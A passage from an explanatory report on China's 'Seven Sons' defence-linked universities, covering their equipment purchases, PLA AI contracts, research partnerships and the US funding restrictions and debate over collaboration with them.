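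Several of the seven also belong to a new MIIT committee on standards for humanoid robots, according to *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers* (Sun, 2026). Other members include Huawei, the AI company SenseTime and a research institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company.

### What the laboratories buy

The Wire China compared Nvidia's list of Chinese partner companies with government procurement records and found that, since 2022, 19 of the partners had won bids to supply five of the seven universities. One of them, Amax Information Technologies (Suzhou), won bids to supply servers to Beihang, Harbin Institute of Technology, Northwestern Polytechnical and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. Its parent company is listed on the stock market in Taiwan and says its headquarters are in California.

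Amax's contracts with the four universities totalled only a little over 7 million yuan, or about $1 million, between 2023 and July 2026. Nearly half of that was a single 3.25 million yuan contract with Nanjing University of Science and Technology for servers with chips that matched Nvidia's specifications. This would equip laboratories, but it is far too little to train a leading language model. Much useful research needs even less. Zhou and colleagues trained and tested all their Informer models on one Nvidia V100 graphics card, and the Northwestern Polytechnical teams used a single Nvidia card for each of their image collections.

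The records list the winning bidder but do not show whether the goods arrived or whether every deal involved Nvidia chips. Some tenders required Nvidia chips or chips of the same specification. Nvidia told The Wire China that joining its partner network does not mean a company receives its products.

Two of the seven universities have also bought robots from Unitree, a Hangzhou company known for its four-legged machines, according to the investigative firm Kharon. Sun, who cites the finding, does not name the two. They were among nearly 30 Chinese universities that bought Unitree robots in the five years before Sun's article. Unitree's robots have appeared in Chinese military exercises with rifles attached. The company says it is a civilian business and that others made the modifications.

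Sun argues that equipment becomes harder to trace once it enters a Chinese university. That is plausible, but it is ordinary for a university with a robotics laboratory to buy Unitree's robots. Research and education accounted for 73.6% of the company's revenue from humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2025.

### Why a method does not reveal its purpose

DIOR's 20 classes include airports, harbours, ships and storage tanks, all of which could interest a military analyst, but also golf courses, tennis courts and windmills. Li and colleagues took ten classes from earlier collections and chose the rest because they were common or had practical uses, such as studying transport. Their paper mentions aircraft carriers as an example of how much objects vary in size, but DIOR has only one class for ships. A detector trained on DIOR alone would give a carrier and a fishing boat the same label.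 Telling them apart would require more detailed labels, which would be much better evidence of a military purpose than DIOR is.

General methods are even weaker evidence of what the research is for. Informer takes in a series of numbers and predicts the next ones, whatever they measure. *A comparative study of non-deep learning, deep learning, and ensemble learning methods* (2022) used it to predict sunspot numbers. An air force could use it unchanged to forecast demand for spare parts.

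Funding is a somewhat better clue, but it can also be ambiguous. The DIOR paper acknowledges funding from the Aerospace Science Foundation of China, the country's main civilian science fund and two provincial programmes. Aerospace research includes airliners and weather satellites as well as missiles.

A Beihang graduate who now teaches in the United States told The Wire China that the university certainly had military contracts, but they were a small part of its work. This is one person's impression, and a student might not know about secret projects.

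Universities occasionally state in purchase documents what the equipment is for. North University of China, which has a history in weapons research but is not one of the seven, wrote in 2022 that it wanted a Unitree robot for "weapon science and technology", according to Kharon's review of the records. Most of the records that The Wire China examined do not give a purpose. In one tender, Northwestern Polytechnical sought servers to process data collected by drones, which might be used for anything from crop surveys to military reconnaissance.

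## Ties to the Chinese military and to foreign co-authors

Papers written with military authors show more directly what the seven universities do for the armed forces than the universities' purchases or general methods do. Contracts with the PLA are even better evidence.

### Joint papers and patents

In one cluster of related papers, CSET found 56 that PLA Air Force researchers had written with colleagues at the seven universities. Almost all were with Northwestern Polytechnical University, perhaps partly because the Air Force Engineering University is also in Xi'an. This count doesn't show how many joint papers exist in total, but 56 on related subjects suggest a lasting relationship.

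The universities also share patents with defence companies. Wang and Zhang (2022), whose research Murphy cites, found that the number of joint patents had risen steadily, especially since 2010. They call the seven the main force behind innovation in military-civil cooperation. A joint patent is probably a closer tie than a joint paper, because the partners normally own the invention together. Their patent count covers all technologies, not just AI.

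### AI contracts with the PLA

After an open tender, the PLA often publishes an award notice naming the winner. For the CSET study *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) gathered 2,857 AI-related notices from January 2023 to December 2024.

The researchers used keyword searches and a language model to pick these notices out of a much larger body of PLA procurement documents. A notice qualified if the purchase would help develop or deploy AI-enabled or autonomous technology. This broad test covers drones and language models, as well as virtual-reality platforms, logistics systems and factory robots. Language models then extracted the winner, the bidders and the price from each notice, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

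The PLA had awarded the contracts to 1,560 organisations. McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 that had won at least two. They credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent if the subsidiary named the parent on its website, and sorted the winners into three types.

| Type of winner | Total stated value | Average contract | Contracts with no stated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | $747,340 | 21% |
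| Companies that report no state ownership | $100.8 million | $170,048 | 22% |
| Research institutions | $43.4 million | $161,438 | 36% |

Each of the seven universities won at least one contract. Together they won 114, about 4% of all the awards and more than a quarter of the 423 that went to research institutions. Northwestern Polytechnical won 33, Harbin Engineering 10, Nanjing University of Science and Technology 9, and the other four a combined 62. Northwestern Polytechnical, Beihang and Beijing Institute of Technology were among the 15 most frequent winners of any type.

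At the average contract value for research institutions, 114 contracts would be worth about $18 million, or a modest $1.3 million a year for each university. This is a rough estimate because some contracts were much larger than the average and many notices give no price.

The contract titles give some idea of what the PLA wanted. Harbin Engineering won a contract to develop a model that reorganises the missions of underwater drone swarms while they keep their formation. This is close to the university's published work on unmanned underwater vehicles. Nanjing University of Science and Technology won a contract for a simulation controller for dexterous robots. In January 2024, Northwestern Polytechnical won about $167,000 to develop a decision and control system that combines people and machines.

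Other titles are much vaguer. Northwestern Polytechnical's contract for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm", worth almost $700,000, could be for nearly anything. McFaul and colleagues conclude that the universities do both basic research and applied work that directly supports the PLA's capabilities. The underwater swarm contract supports that conclusion well, but contract titles give little technical detail, and award notices do not show whether the PLA ever used the results.

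The true number of contracts is almost certainly higher than 114. The collection leaves out classified purchases and is missing some notices from the first four months of 2023. A supplier that does well in an open tender may also get later work by private invitation. But the broad definition of AI probably includes some projects that a computer scientist would not call AI research.

Civilian universities also win these PLA contracts, so having one does not set the seven apart from other Chinese universities, although Northwestern Polytechnical's 33 contracts stand out. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which left the group decades ago, won 15, more than Harbin Engineering. Tsinghua and Beijing Jiaotong University each won seven. East China Normal University won five, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles understand their surroundings, although the Australian Strategic Policy Institute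 (ASPI) had rated it a low-risk partner for foreign researchers.

### Where graduates work

The Seven Sons stand out more as a source of staff for state defence firms. CSET found that they supplied three quarters of the graduates these firms recruited from 29 leading Chinese universities in 2019.

The three-quarters figure is the seven's share of the graduates that defence firms hired from the 29 universities, not the share of the seven's graduates who went into defence. For example, if the firms hired 3,000 of the seven's 30,000 graduates in a year and 1,000 from the other 22 universities, the seven would account for three quarters of the hires, but only one in ten of their graduates would have joined a defence firm. The figure also covers graduates in every subject, so it does not show how many AI specialists the firms hired.

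The universities are proud of the connection. Murphy quotes a text by Beijing Institute of Technology's party propaganda department that says the university inherited "the spirit of military work". He points out that scholars and graduates may not all feel the same way.

### Partners at home and abroad

Murphy's study of the universities' research partners is the fullest available. It covers the universities' English-language papers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics from 2013 to 2022, but has no separate figures for AI. Harbin Institute of Technology, Beihang, Northwestern Polytechnical and Beijing Institute of Technology published the most. Electrical engineering, materials science and applied physics were among the top six fields at all seven universities, and mechanical engineering, automation and telecommunications also ranked high. Harbin Engineering published many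 papers on nuclear science.

Most of the papers had authors only in China. The share was highest at Harbin Institute of Technology (89.7%) and lowest at Northwestern Polytechnical (75.7%), so about 10% to 24% of each university's papers had a foreign partner. For all Chinese papers in 2022, 19% had one, according to figures Murphy cites from Johnson and colleagues. The figures cover different periods, but the seven universities do not seem unusually closed or international.

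Within China, researchers at the seven universities mostly wrote with colleagues at their own university. Beihang had more than 35,000 papers with no outside author. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a huge state research organisation, was the most frequent outside partner for nearly all of the seven. Apart from the academy and one another, their partners tended to be nearby universities. Beihang and Beijing Institute of Technology often wrote with Tsinghua and Peking universities, and Northwestern Polytechnical with Xi'an Jiaotong University.

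The United States was the largest foreign partner throughout, followed in 2022 by Britain, Australia, Singapore and Canada. Beihang and Beijing Institute of Technology had the most papers with foreign co-authors and especially strong ties with American institutions.

Papers with American co-authors rose for six years, then began to fall in 2019. The decline was broadly similar at all seven universities, though it was steepest at Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical. Murphy does not know the reason, and he did not check whether other Chinese universities had the same decline.

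The visa proclamation and the Entity List additions of 2020 came too late to have started the fall, although they may have deepened it. Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical had been on the Entity List since 2001, so a new listing cannot explain why their American papers fell the most. General distrust between China and the United States is a more likely cause, and from 2020 the pandemic must have made it harder to start new projects.

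There is less evidence on Europe. Murphy notes that journalists in Britain, Germany and Sweden have questioned work with the seven. ASPI, which keeps a public tracker of Chinese universities' defence links, reports that Chinese universities still have partnerships with British and European institutions, some explicitly intended to advance China's aerospace industry.

### The dispute over collaboration

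The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, argued in 2020 that joint research with the seven universities helps China's military. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), the US House of Representatives' Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reviewed Pentagon-funded research that involved Chinese partners with military connections. The subjects included hypersonic flight, quantum sensing, semiconductors and AI. More than 700 of the publications it found, just over half, had links to Chinese defence research and industry, according to Lokmat Times' *Pentagon tightens research security after probe flags China-linked collaborations*.

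CRSI (2026), a study by the Center for Research Security and Integrity, covered American collaboration with Chinese defence laboratories across all federal funders. Li (2026) reports in *Chinese Defense Labs Exploit Nearly $1 Billion in US Research Funds* that the study identified nearly 1,800 joint papers from January 2019 to July 2025 and nearly $1 billion in related research funding.

Both counts cover many fields besides AI and many institutions besides the seven. A joint paper may acknowledge an American grant that paid only for the American authors' work, so the $1 billion is not a sum that went to China. The committee mainly objects to China gaining access to the research itself.

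Murphy accepts that work with the seven universities carries a higher risk because of their defence ties. But he thinks a university should judge each project, the people involved and the field, because a categorical ban would also stop work that has nothing to do with defence or whose results everyone can use. He did not study the social sciences and humanities, where he expects the risks to be very different.

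His other argument is about what the United States would lose. Scholars at Chinese institutions are American scientists' most frequent foreign co-authors in science and engineering, and Chinese students earned 17% of American doctorates in those fields in 2020. Colleagues in China have told Murphy that Chinese laboratories often provide labour and expensive equipment for projects that Americans design and lead. This evidence is anecdotal, but if such arrangements are common, the United States also benefits from the collaboration.

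Suspicion also does harm. Murphy cites a survey of scientists of Chinese origin working in the United States, in which 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 65% were worried about collaborating with China.

Much of the disagreement is about what a partnership adds to a published paper. Anyone in the PLA can read the paper on Informer, Beihang's forecasting method, and could have done so if its American co-authors had published it alone. A ban on co-authorship would not prevent that. But a partnership can also give people knowledge they pick up by working together, such as which approaches failed or how to run a difficult experiment. This knowledge probably matters more for hypersonic testing than for a forecasting program with published code, which is a reason to judge partnerships by field. It is also very hard to measure, and these counts of papers don't measure it.

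Deciding case by case is also difficult in practice, because an American professor can assess a project's subject but has little chance of finding out what else the Chinese partner's laboratory does, especially if some of it is secret. A ban on listed institutions avoids that problem, but its effectiveness depends on which institutions are listed. McFaul and colleagues found that most of the PLA's AI suppliers outside the state-owned companies were not under American sanctions. They warn that blanket restrictions could disrupt productive research and isolate American scientists, and they want policy to be based on evidence about particular institutions.

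Universities have sometimes cut ties even when no law required it. After a House committee report in 2024, the University of Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong, and Berkeley ended one with Tsinghua.

### American funding rules

The Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, keeps a list of foreign institutions that it considers a threat to the research it funds. It is known as the 1286 list, after a section of the 2019 defence act. The latest version, *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, includes all seven universities.

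Since fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, the department has been barred from funding fundamental research that universities do with anyone on the list. A senior official can waive the ban for an individual grant if that serves national security. In January 2026, the department extended the ban to institutions on a dozen other government lists, including the Entity List, and to research that uses their equipment. The seven are on both the original list and the Entity List.

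The Department of War (2026) also has a guide for officials who review grant proposals. It dates from 9 March 2026 and was to take effect within 60 days, according to Northwestern University's *Department of War Issues Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research* (2026). (This Northwestern is in Illinois and has no connection with Northwestern Polytechnical.) The guide applies to the lead scientists on a project. For someone with ties to Beihang, it works like this:

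| Tie to Beihang | Result |
|---|---|
| The proposed project includes joint research with Beihang | No funding without a waiver |
| The scientist wrote a journal paper with a Beihang academic in the past five years | Funding possible, with steps to reduce the risk |
| The scientist held a post at Beihang in the past five years | Funding possible, with steps to reduce the risk |
| The scientist was a student at Beihang but never held a post there | Does not count as an affiliation |

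The rules ban current projects, while officials judge past ties case by case and decide what steps are enough. The guide states that co-authorship alone is not a reason to reject a proposal, but the department warns researchers that working with someone from a listed institution may harm their eligibility for federal money. A cautious scientist might well avoid working with Beihang altogether, even on projects the Pentagon does not fund.

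The list has also grown far beyond the seven. According to Kharon, early versions concentrated on them and a few PLA academies, and later ones added dozens of military schools and defence laboratories. Civilian universities began to appear in 2025. By the summer of 2026, the Department of War had listed 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. The newest included Fudan, Shandong and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities. One of Tsinghua's policy centres is on the list, but the university as a whole is not, despite its seven PLA contracts.

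Nazak Nikakhtar, a lawyer and former Commerce Department official, told Kharon that governments tend to use a new power first on targets that are easy to justify and then widen its use. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of politicising scientific cooperation. In *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, experts warned that the additions could do substantial harm to American research.

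In August 2026, the Department of War ordered 30 American academic institutions to review their ties with listed organisations. By 19 October, the reviews had ended more than 80 collaborations with Chinese institutions, according to *Moolenaar* (2026), a press release from the Select Committee on the CCP. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, did not say how many of them involved the seven universities.

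Moolenaar has proposed a bill, the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act, that would require every federal research agency to adopt a similar ban. Congress had not passed it by then. If it became law, a scientist at Berkeley could no longer use a grant from the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, for joint work with Beihang.
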